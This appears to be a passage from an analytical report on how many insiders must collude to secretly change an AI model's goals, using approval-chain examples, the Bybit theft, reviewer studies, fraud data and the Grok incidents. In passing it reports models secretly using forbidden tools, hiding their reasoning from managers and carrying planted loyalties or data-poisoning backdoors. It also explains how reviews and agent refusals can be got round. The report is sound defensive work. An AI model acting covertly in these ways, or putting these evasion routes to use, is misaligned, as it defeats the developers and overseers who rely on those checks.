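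*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) quotes the American government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". A security office wants to prevent both, but a collusion threshold counts only the people who know they are helping, because they are the ones a conspirator has to persuade and who might talk.

### Who has to know

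To find out who has to know about the collusion, the analyst asks what evidence each approver looks at before signing and who can change that evidence. This extends the method for permissions that people can grant themselves. At each step, the group also gains every approval that an honest colleague would give based on evidence the group controls.

Suppose Goran compares the hash of the weights on the servers with an approved hash in a release file. If Emil can edit that file, he can enter the hash of his altered weights. Goran will then find a match and clear the weights, and Farah will approve them because Goran has.

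| How the approvers check the weights | People who act | People who must know |
|---|---|---|
| Farah and Goran each compare them with a record nobody can alter | 3 | Emil, Farah and Goran |
| Farah relies on Goran's clearance | 3 | Emil and Goran |
| Farah relies on Goran, who relies on a file Emil can edit | 3 | Emil |
| Farah and Goran both read a dashboard that Mira maintains | 4 | Emil and Mira |

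Mira has none of the three permissions on route B, so an analyst working from the access list would miss her. Adding more approvers who read her dashboard would not raise the threshold.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, taking more than $1.4 billion, although at least three authorised people had to sign each transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how the thieves obtained genuine signatures from people who thought they were approving a routine transfer.

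Bybit's signers viewed and approved transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe. The attackers altered the page's code through a Safe developer's compromised computer. The page worked normally until a Bybit signer approved a transfer from this wallet, when the new code took four steps:

1. It saved a copy of the transfer on the screen.
2. It replaced the transfer with a transaction that would give the attackers control of the wallet.
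3. It sent the replacement to the signer's own device to be signed.
4. It restored the original transfer, with the new signature attached, for the next signer to see.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said that all the signers had seen the correct address on the page and that he had not checked the data on his hardware wallet, the separate device that holds the signing key.

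The device could have given Zhou a second view of the transaction, but that view would have been hard to interpret. Rivas and his co-authors compared how the genuine and false transactions would look on such devices and found them easy to confuse, because neither was readable to people. The most important difference was a single field that changed from 0 to 1. Even that might not have seemed odd, since Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type in January.

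The investigations agree that the attack began at Safe. Bybit (2025) announced that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials, and that two outside firms, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign of a breach in Bybit's own systems. DL News, which saw Sygnia's report, quotes it as tracing the attack to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure, and Safe confirmed the findings. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* notes that the FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, the North Korean group it also blamed for the Ronin theft.

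None of the signers was a conspirator. The three signatures protected Bybit against one dishonest signer, but anyone who could change the page's code, including a dishonest developer at Safe, could collect all three. Requiring ten signatures would have helped only if one of the extra signers had understood what the device displayed. An analyst should not count approvers as independent if they rely on the same screen, tool or summary.

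Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers check a transaction a second time by calculating its hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it with the one on their device. Farah could similarly calculate the hash of the weights on a computer that neither Emil nor Mira can alter and compare it with a tamper-proof record. Ben's job on route A is harder because he has to judge whether a training file's contents are harmless, and a hash can only confirm that the file is the one he reviewed.

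### How often reviewers catch planted faults

Two experiments on software reviews suggest how often people notice such faults. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code without telling them that the study was about security. Some received code with a textbook flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The rest received code that accepted negative numbers, which users could exploit. After the first review, the researchers revealed that the code had a security flaw and let anyone who had missed it look again, but 60 people still didn't find it.

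Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether instructions help people find security flaws. They gave 150 people 160 lines of code with two flaws: it wrote passwords to a log file and protected stored passwords with an obsolete method. They told 117 people from the start to look for security problems and gave the other 33, the control group, no special instructions.

| Planted flaw | Found without a security prompt | Found with a prompt |
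|---|---|---|
| Commands inserted into a database query | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative numbers accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Passwords written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 54 of 117 (46%) |
| Obsolete password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 73 of 117 (62%) |

The figures with a prompt are not directly comparable across the flaws, because those for the first two combine both reviews by the same people, while those for the other two come from people who received the instruction before they started. In the 2022 experiment, some of the 117 also had a security checklist, but it made no significant difference, even when it covered only points relevant to the code.

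One reviewer in the control group who missed the obsolete method explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Requiring an extra signature can therefore weaken a review if each signer leaves the hard part to the other.

The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, and employees with more at stake might look harder. But the flaws were well-known kinds, while a dishonest insider can choose a flaw that colleagues are unlikely to recognise. Sabotage of AI research also seems hard to catch. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors fully identified only 17 per cent of the planted faults they encountered and were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

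### When a reviewer counts as a full person

If Ben would notice a harmful change only 21 per cent of the time, Ana might take the chance instead of recruiting him.

Even a much better reviewer may not be enough if Ana can try again. When Ben catches a fault, she can apologise for the mistake and submit a change with a different fault. If he has a 65 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one of three attempts will get past him. To prevent this, the developer has to record rejected changes and have someone outside Ana's group look for patterns in them.

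Repetition can also work against her. If her plan needs five separate changes and Ben has a 21 per cent chance of catching each, he has a 69 per cent chance of catching at least one. That figure is probably too high, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise one kind of fault will tend to miss it every time.

Ben should therefore count as a full person if he examines the data itself, knows to look for tampering, and reports what he finds to someone who will investigate. The developer should also have evidence that he catches most realistic faults, which it can get by planting some without telling him and removing any he misses before training.

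Ten planted faults are too few for a reliable test. A reviewer who catches only half of faults has about a one in 18 chance of catching at least eight of the ten. With forty faults, the same reviewer's chance of catching at least 32 is below one in 10,000. If Ben's results are mediocre, counting him as half a person would be misleading, because Ana either has to recruit him or doesn't. The analyst can report the threshold with and without him, along with his detection rate.

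### Counting AI agents

An AI agent, which uses software to carry out multi-step tasks, adds nobody to the count if one person can instruct it. Suppose Ana's agents add training data, approve it and launch the training run. Ana no longer needs Ben or Chloe, so route A takes two people instead of four (Ana and Dev, who signs off the audit). Route B still takes three people, so route A now sets the developer's threshold, which falls from three to two.

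In the command graph, an arrow runs to each agent from everyone who can instruct it, edit its standing instructions or retrain the model it runs on. Each of those people gains the agent's permissions, and the agent does not count toward the collusion threshold. If Ana can instruct ten agents that each have to approve the data, she can supply all ten approvals.

An agent can also lower the threshold when Ana has no control over it. Suppose Ben lets his own agent approve data and never reads any himself. If the agent would miss the tampering, Ana doesn't need Ben to collude, because he would help her without knowing it.

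| Arrangement on route A | People who must know | Threshold of route A |
|---|---|---|
| Ben reviews the data carefully and Chloe launches the run | Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev | 4 |
| Ben's agent approves the data and misses the tampering | Ana, Chloe and Dev | 3 |
| Ana can instruct the agents that approve data and launch the run | Ana and Dev | 2 |
| Ana can also instruct the agent whose audit summary Dev signs unread | Ana | 1 |

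The analyst has to consider what an agent could do as well as what the access records say it may do. Pistillo, Stix and their co-authors cite tests in which models secretly tried to use tools they were not allowed to use. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, warn that malign insiders or hostile states could subvert a company's AI systems, for example with covert prompts or poisoned data. If many of a developer's agents run on the same model, someone who makes that model secretly loyal to them gains a helper wherever those agents work.

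An improper order to an AI agent is easier to detect in one respect than an order to a colleague, because it usually has to be written rather than spoken. A developer can store an agent's instructions where the person who wrote them cannot delete them, and have someone outside that person's group search them. This check would be weaker if the person could divide the plan into requests that each looked harmless.

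### How much of this work AI does now

Developers have already given AI much of the work of AI research, but less of the job of directing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research, but that humans remained involved and the research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

A change can involve people and still have a low collusion threshold. If one engineer steers an agent through the change and nobody else examines it, the threshold is one. To measure how often more than one person is needed, Google would have to count the changes that had a second person who understood them and whom the first could not overrule.

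*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. If the same pattern holds at the example developer, agents could take over much of Chloe's work on training runs sooner than the engineering behind a release.

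*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is by METR, an outside evaluator with unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this estimate.

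The collusion threshold falls when agents take over approvals, or when they produce so much work that the remaining human approvers stop reading it. Faster research does not lower the threshold by itself, since a company could give agents nearly all its coding and still require three people to examine each release.

### When an agent could count as a check

An agent might refuse to help Ana, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, or it might report her. A company whose agents reliably did either could be safer than one that relied on busy employees, because an agent can read every example in a dataset and Ana cannot offer it a promotion.

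The evidence so far is mixed. Pistillo, Stix and their colleagues cite tests in which models tried to report information without telling the people in charge of them. They class this as an insider risk because it could leak secrets, and caution that models may not act the same way in real use. A developer that trained its models never to report anything would reduce that risk but also lose a possible check on its staff. Martin and Mercer describe a test in which a model traded shares on an insider tip, even though it had been told the company disapproved, and then hid its reasons from its manager.

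Before counting an agent as a check, the developer would have to show that it recognises improper instructions even when they come with a plausible excuse. This is difficult because some researchers have good reasons to ask for poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger needed thousands of disloyal conversations for their experiment, and Ana could claim to be running a similar one. The agent would need a way to confirm that claim with someone other than Ana.

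Refusal alone is not enough either. If an agent refuses each improper request with 99 per cent probability, independently of the others, Ana has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts. She could also give the job to an older or more compliant model. The agent therefore has to report her first serious attempt to somebody outside her group, and she must be unable to block the report, replace the agent or rewrite its instructions.

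Developers can test all this by planting improper instructions, as they would plant faults to test Ben. The tests should resemble ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Developers also have to repeat the tests whenever they change the model or its instructions.

If an agent passes, the threshold rises by the number of people Ana would have to recruit to disable it. Suppose Omar's security team controls the agent that approves training data, and any one member can switch it off unnoticed. Ana can still instruct the agent that launches the run, so route A takes Ana, Dev and one member of Omar's team, a threshold of three. If it took two members to switch off the approval agent, the threshold would be four.

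As with data monitors, extra copies of the same agent would probably share its blind spots. An agent built on another company's model might not share them, but if Ana could write its instructions, it wouldn't increase the number of people needed to collude.

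## What each additional required person buys

Suppose one employee in a hundred would help to change a model's goals secretly, and each employee's willingness is independent of everyone else's. If 30 people at an AI developer can each replace the model's weights alone, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). The developer could instead divide the job into three permissions and give each to a different ten of the 30. A plot would then need a willing person in each group, which has a 0.09 per cent chance, or (1 − 0.99¹⁰)³, about 300 times lower.

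| Permissions on the route | Holders of each | Chance of a willing holder for every permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26% |
| 2 | 15 | 2% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.09% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.00007% |

If a fraction *q* of the staff are willing to collude and *h* people hold each permission, every permission the developer adds to the route multiplies the risk by 1 − (1 − *q*)ʰ. When *q* is 1 per cent, adding a permission held by one person cuts the risk to a hundredth of what it was, adding one held by ten people cuts it to about a tenth, and adding one held by a hundred people cuts it only to 63 per cent.

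Developers often authorise more people for convenience, for example so that somebody can always approve a release at night. The next table shows what this does to a route with three permissions. The threshold is three in every row.

| Holders of each permission | Minimal conspiracies | Chance of a willing holder for all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
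| 20 | 8,000 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 6% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 25% |

With a hundred holders for each permission, the three-person route is almost as risky as the one-person route with 30 holders. As long as the three-person route's risk is small, it roughly equals the number of minimal conspiracies (groups that need every member) times one in a million, the chance that all three members of a given group are willing.

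These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows what share of an AI developer's staff would join a plot. If 5 per cent would, the risk would be 79 per cent for the one-permission route with 30 holders and 6.5 per cent for the three-permission route with ten holders each, a 12-fold reduction. If 0.1 per cent would, the reduction would be about 30,000-fold. Separation of duties therefore reduces risk most, proportionally, at a company whose staff are already very honest, and it is a poor substitute for careful hiring.

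### Recruiting accomplices

Willing employees still have to find each other, and they risk being reported each time they ask a colleague. Suppose Emil wants to use a route that needs *k* people, including himself. Each colleague he approaches reports him with probability *r* and otherwise joins. He succeeds only if none of the *k* − 1 colleagues reports him, which has probability (1 − *r*)ᵏ⁻¹.

| People needed | 5% report | 20% report | 50% report |
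|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 64% | 25% |
| 4 | 86% | 51% | 13% |
| 5 | 81% | 41% | 6% |

At a threshold of one, Emil can act without telling any colleague, so the only safeguard is his own honesty. Each additional required person adds protection only to the extent that staff are willing to report. If 5 per cent of staff would report, raising the threshold from one to five would still leave Emil an 81 per cent chance of approaching the four colleagues he needs without being reported.

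*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) quotes a study of accounting fraud by Dai and Handley-Schachler, who observed that a conspiracy is easier to detect partly because someone asked to join may report it.

The formula overstates Emil's chances, because many people would neither join him nor report him. Suppose 10 per cent of the people he approaches agree, 20 per cent report him, and 70 per cent refuse but keep quiet. If only one person holds each permission, he has a 10 per cent chance of getting each one, and a 0.01 per cent chance of getting all four that he needs for a group of five. If ten people hold each permission, he can try the next person after every quiet refusal. His chance is then 32 per cent for each permission and 1.1 per cent for all four, which is about a hundred times higher than with one holder each.

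The extra holders also raise the chance that somebody reports a conspirator while he looks for his first accomplice, from 20 to 65 per cent. A cautious conspirator might therefore give up after one refusal, so the extra holders would mostly help one who is reckless or whom a foreign government has promised to rescue.

### Friends, factions and patrons

Both models assume that people decide independently. Four successive heads of engine development at Volkswagen joined its emissions fraud. If one manager in a hundred were willing, and each decided independently, the chance of four in a row would be one in 100 million. The four far more likely had something in common, such as pressure to sell diesel cars or a deception that each inherited from the last.

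To see how a common cause changes the numbers, suppose one developer in a hundred contains a faction that half of its permission holders would support. At the other 99, about one holder in 200 is willing. Across all the developers, one holder in a hundred is still willing.

| Route | Risk if everyone is independent | Risk with an occasional faction |
|---|---|---|
| One permission, 30 holders | 26% | 15% |
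| Three permissions, ten holders each | 0.09% | 1% |
| Four permissions, ten holders each | 0.008% | 1% |

Dividing the job into three now makes it about 15 times safer, rather than 300 times. The fourth permission adds almost no safety, because a faction that half the holders support will nearly always have a member in each group of ten. If each permission had only one holder, a fourth would still halve the risk, much less than the hundredfold reduction it would bring if people were independent.

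Friendship has a similar effect on recruitment, since Emil can choose whom to ask. If half the staff would report a stranger who approached them, he has a 6 per cent chance of assembling a group of five from strangers. His chance rises to 81 per cent if his friends hold the permissions he needs and only 5 per cent of them would report him. A manager with power over careers may find recruitment even easier. Shared beliefs can also make recruitment harder, for example if a whole team thinks that no individual should control a powerful AI system.

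An outside party that recruits each required person can spare them the risk of approaching one another. A hostile state could bribe Emil, Farah and Goran separately, or get its own people hired into their jobs, and none of the three would have to know about the others. If Farah reported the offer, the developer would learn that someone had tried to corrupt an approver, but not that Emil had already accepted a bribe.

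### The internet's root key

DNSSEC, a long-running internet security system, tries to prevent such common causes by using people with different employers. It lets computers check that the internet's address records are genuine, through a chain of checks that starts from a single root key. ICANN, which looks after this key, takes it out of a safe at formal ceremonies. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) explains that each ceremony needs at least three of the seven outside representatives assigned to that site. ICANN does not pay them or cover their expenses, so that they stay independent. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, people directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root records, cannot take the role.

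ICANN also separates duties among its own staff. *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010) describes a design in which one person holds the combination to the equipment safe and another holds the combination to the safe with the representatives' credentials. A table in *DNSSEC Tutorial* (Lamb, 2010) lists the minimum as three outsiders and five insiders.

The Internet Society's *Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC)* (2015) quotes a blog post by Ólafur Guðmundsson that puts the chance of conspirators compromising the root key below one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of participants are dishonest. The post attributes this to the system's specification, but the quotation includes no calculation. Lamb's notes, which advise other organisations on choosing an acceptable level of risk, suggest that such a number can be a target rather than a result: "internal collusion – pick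 a number: 1 in a million?" The figure is therefore too weakly supported to be a precedent for calculating a developer's risk.

If each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', it is easy to get the chance of collusion below one in a million. At a 5 per cent rate of dishonesty, the chance that at least three of seven outsiders are dishonest is about one in 270. If five particular insiders also have to be dishonest, the combined chance is about one in 850 million. But if there were even a one-in-10,000 chance of something corrupting all five insiders and three outsiders together, the true risk would be about 85,000 times the calculated risk.

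Like Bybit's signers, honest cardholders can fail together. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* points out that this can happen if they all rely on the same mistaken script. An AI developer can more safely copy the practice of choosing unpaid outsiders than rely on the one-in-a-million figure, although the outsiders would also need enough expertise to notice a problem with a model.

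### What fraud cases show

Evidence from workplace fraud also suggests that dishonest people often act in groups. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, almost half of which involved more than one person.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
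| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

In the survey, frauds by three or more people were more common than frauds by two. They should have been much less common if few colleagues were willing to take part and each decided independently. A likely explanation is that people recruit friends and business partners, or join a scheme that is already running.

Not all of these accomplices would count towards a collusion threshold. Other employees made up 48 per cent, while 29 per cent were vendors and 11 per cent were customers. Vendors and customers usually hold no permissions inside the company. Some frauds, such as bribery, also inherently require a second person, and 62 per cent of corruption cases involved several people.

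The losses are harder to interpret. ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they are better at getting round controls. But a large theft may also need more people, and senior staff, who can steal more, may recruit accomplices more easily. Each investigator reported on the largest case they had handled between January 2024 and September 2025, so the survey probably contains more large frauds and group frauds than a random sample would.

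Undiscovered frauds are a bigger problem. If investigators catch lone fraudsters twice as often as groups, lone fraudsters commit about 34 per cent of all frauds, not the 51 per cent found in the survey. If they catch groups twice as often, the figure is about 68 per cent. The survey can't show which is closer, and ACFE acknowledges that the full extent of fraud may never be measurable. The survey also doesn't record people who considered a fraud but gave up because they would have needed a colleague's help. An estimate of what a second signature prevents would have to include these cases, because in them separation of duties worked.

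The survey provides little evidence about AI research. Technology was among the industries with the highest rates of collusion, at 54 per cent of cases, but only 15 cases in the survey came from research and development departments. Most of the frauds were committed for money, and someone who would refuse to fake an invoice might still join a plot for ideological reasons.

### How long a group can keep a secret

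Once a group has formed, any member could expose it, by accident or on purpose. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gave every conspirator the same small chance *p* of doing so each year. For a group of constant size *N*, the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

L = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated.

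| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest rate, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5 per cent can have about 2,500 members if the secret must last five years, and 125 if it must last a century. With the FBI rate, the same formula gives a five-year limit of 42.

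Both limits are far above any likely collusion threshold. Even at the FBI rate, the chance of a leak within five years is 0.2 per cent for a group of two and 0.6 per cent for a group of five. If the model is right about small groups, adding three people to a plot adds almost nothing to the risk of a leak after they join, and nearly all their value to the developer comes from the chance that they refuse to join and report the plan.

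The model may well be wrong about small groups. Grimes mentions that Watergate, which involved relatively few people, came out quickly, and he expects the real leak rate for most conspiracies to be higher than the lowest estimate. Hagen argues that the estimates may be too high, because all three secrets behind them came out and nobody can count the ones that never did. The cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal the surveillance.

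The number of conspirators is also doubtful. Grimes used the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people would have known about the programme. Overcounting lowers the estimated chance that any one person will leak, and Grimes did it deliberately to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. But when the model is applied to conspiracy theories, overcounting makes exposure look more likely. Grimes assumed a faked moon landing would have involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, and concluded that it would almost certainly have been exposed within four years. Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal it.

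Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed a mathematical error that affected groups whose size changes over time. The formula for a constant group still holds.

The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites, makes the most useful criticism for an AI developer, which is that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. All three worked in or for the institution involved. Snowden discovered the surveillance programme, Frederic Whitehurst found misconduct in an FBI laboratory, and Peter Buxtun, a health official, grew worried about the Tuskegee study. A developer can encourage such discoveries by letting more employees see training data and release records without giving them permission to change anything.

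Conspirators may not need to keep their secret for long. Hagen repeats David Coady's point that a plot can succeed before anyone exposes it. A model's secret loyalty might have to stay hidden only until the model passes it to its successor, perhaps a few months later.

### More people or better detection

A developer could spend the same money on requiring another signature or on making a plot easier to discover. If a route needs three people and 20 per cent of those approached at the company would report the approach, a lone instigator who must recruit two others has a 64 per cent chance of success.

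| Change | Instigator's chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| One more person has to join | 51% |
| Four more people have to join | 26% |
| An audit that the group cannot influence catches half of all changes | 32% |
| Half of those approached report the plot, instead of 20% | 25% |

Raising the reporting rate to 50 per cent does slightly more than adding four required people. In general, one extra required person is worth as much as an independent check whose chance of catching the change equals the reporting rate. At this company, any independent audit that catches more than 20 per cent of changes is worth more than another required person.

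That comparison fails if the group can recruit whoever runs the audit. Suppose the audit catches half of all changes, but Dev, who runs it, would report an approach only 20 per cent of the time. The group will approach Dev, and the audit then adds no more protection than a fourth signature would. A more sensitive audit would not help. The developer would have to make Dev more likely to report, or keep the auditor's identity from the group.

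A higher reporting rate can also deter people from trying. Suppose an instigator would gain ten times as much from success as they would lose from failure. The attempt is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above one in 11, or about 9 per cent. If 20 per cent of colleagues would report the plot, the developer needs a threshold of 12 to bring the chance below that level. If half would report it, a threshold of five is enough. Someone who expected to gain control of a government would accept much worse odds.

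Data on workplace fraud give some reason to invest in reporting. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Colleagues may find it harder to recognise tampering with a model than theft, so training staff to spot wrongdoing would probably matter more at an AI developer than in other workplaces.

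Defenders may also have five advantages against secret loyalties that they lack against harmful goals a model picks up by accident:

1. Planting a loyalty may leave traces. A developer can try the same method on its own models and learn what to look for.
2. An insider who gets AI agents to do the work has to explain to them, in words, what he or she wants.
3. Models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same principal, so they can check each other's work.
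4. Discovering a loyalty can lead investigators to the person who planted it, who then loses the chance to try again.
5. Only a limited number of people are plausible principals, so auditors can test for each of them.

The second advantage is especially valuable where the threshold is low. A lone engineer with a team of agents has no human accomplice who could report the plan, but a written order leaves evidence that an honest colleague could find.

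Cross-checking between companies works only while several of them have models of similar ability. A state with agents at more than one developer could also undermine it by planting the same loyalty in each developer's models. The fourth advantage is also weaker against a state, which can replace an agent who gets caught, and weaker still against an executive whom nobody at the company can dismiss.

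Nobody has yet shown that the first advantage works against a loyalty designed to avoid leaving traces. It may, because the conspirators need a test to confirm that the loyalty took hold, and a defender might discover the same test.

With 50 triggering conditions and Lamerton and Roger's 20 audits for each combination of person and condition, testing for loyalty to the 25 or so most worrying political and corporate leaders would take 25,000 audits. Adding every insider with access to training could lengthen the list to 2,000 people, which would require two million audits, and the search could still miss a loyalty.

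## What is known about the count at today's AI developers

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of an AI model. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that the intern, unhappy with how it allocated resources, tampered with code in June and July. ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), which Insurance Journal (2024) notes is an unusually large sum to demand from an intern.

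Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the posts exaggerated. In *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, Chen reports that the company said the intern worked on advertising technology and that the episode did not affect its commercial projects or its large language models.

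If the allegation is true, one junior person could disrupt a training project for weeks. But the intern allegedly altered code to damage the project, not to give a model new goals, and ByteDance found out. The case is evidence of weak checks on one team's training code in 2024. It does not show whether the same person could have changed a model's goals unnoticed.

The second case is closer to the subject because it involved what a model said to the public. In May 2025, an xAI employee changed the standing instructions in Grok's system prompt. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, video games and a streaming service (Newsday, 2025). Nothing in xAI's account suggests a change to the model's weights.

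xAI did have a review process for such edits. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as admitting that it "was circumvented in this incident". On paper, then, a prompt change took at least two people, and in practice one was enough to make it.

Users noticed the change within hours, so it does not strictly prove a collusion threshold of one. However, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck, who tested Grok that day, thought that a mistake by whoever wrote the instruction made the answer appear far more often than intended. A more careful employee might have kept a similar instruction running for much longer.

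Three months earlier, another xAI employee had changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone for confirmation, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. The employee told Grok to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Because the edit favoured two people, it resembles a secret loyalty more than the May change does. But it was a single written instruction about sources, and xAI said the employee had acted on their own initiative.

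After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could review every change. Outside review can raise the collusion threshold for prompt changes, but only if the published prompt is the one Grok is using. An insider who could edit the live prompt without updating the public copy would avoid that review.

### Why Grok looked up Musk's opinions

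In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. This behaviour is harder to interpret because perhaps nobody deliberately added it. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

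Willison doubted that a hidden instruction was responsible, because Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk. His best guess was that the model arrived at Musk's opinions by reasoning from the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later.

Other specialists disagreed about the cause. In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, Tim Kellogg called the behaviour "baked into the core of Grok", while Talia Ringer suggested that the model took the question as a request for xAI's or Musk's opinion.

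| Explanation | Evidence | People who planned it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in the system prompt | Grok repeated its prompt, which did not mention Musk | At least one |
| The model inferred that it should agree with its owner | Asking "who should one support" instead of "who do you support" led to a broader search | None |
| The model thought the user wanted the company's view | The same change of wording fits this explanation too | None |
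| Someone trained the preference in deliberately | No direct evidence, but the behaviour could look the same | At least one |

xAI first responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to answer from independent analysis. It also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). That suggests the company itself traced part of the problem to training.

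xAI released a model that sometimes deferred to one man, and members of the public discovered this within days. Either the company's own tests missed the behaviour or its staff did not think it important enough to delay the release. The case is therefore some evidence about detection, but if nobody planned the behaviour, it does not show how many people such a plan would need.

Subtler favouritism can take much more work to find. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 forms of question. They compared how favourably each model discussed its own maker with how favourably it discussed the others. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were significantly more favourable to their own makers, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba were not.

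The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always defended its own company and always condemned the rest. No single conversation would reveal a tilt of that size, so the result shows that models can favour a particular party in ways that ordinary use would not expose. It does not prove a secret loyalty at any of the four companies, because Finke and Casper do not know whether developers caused the tilt deliberately, accidentally or not at all.

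### What developers say they require

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed accounts of controls that need more than one person. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security standard the company adopted with Claude Opus 4. The standard includes two-party authorisation and a formal process for managing system changes. The company's announcement says that two people must authorise access to model weights, and that this is one of more than 100 security controls.

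Those controls are meant to stop thieves from getting the weights out of the company, but a conspirator who wants to change a model's goals can leave the weights where they are. The American research organisation RAND points out in its 2024 study of how to protect weights that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. Changing a model can also involve far less data, and that data enters the company rather than leaving it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents, or about one megabyte of text, were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

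| Control | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on a covert change of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Slows the copying of large files | None |
| Two people authorise access to weights | A thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague | May add a person on the weight-swapping route, if it covers writing as well as reading |
| Only approved software runs on staff computers | Blocks many hacking tools | Little, if the insider uses the company's own tools |
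| Managed changes to code and systems | Makes it harder to weaken other defences | May add a reviewer, if it covers training data and prompts |

Anthropic's 2025 standard also excluded the insiders who matter most for a collusion threshold. It covered "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from staff with no access to the systems that process weights. It left out sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have continuing access to these systems or can request temporary access. Emil, who writes to the weight store at the example developer, would be a sophisticated insider.

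Anthropic has since paid more attention to tampering. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether its service's outputs come from a specific set of weights. At the example developer, such a check could expose weights that Emil had swapped after the audit, as long as his group could not change which set counted as correct. It would not help against poisoned training data, because the approved weights would already be disloyal.

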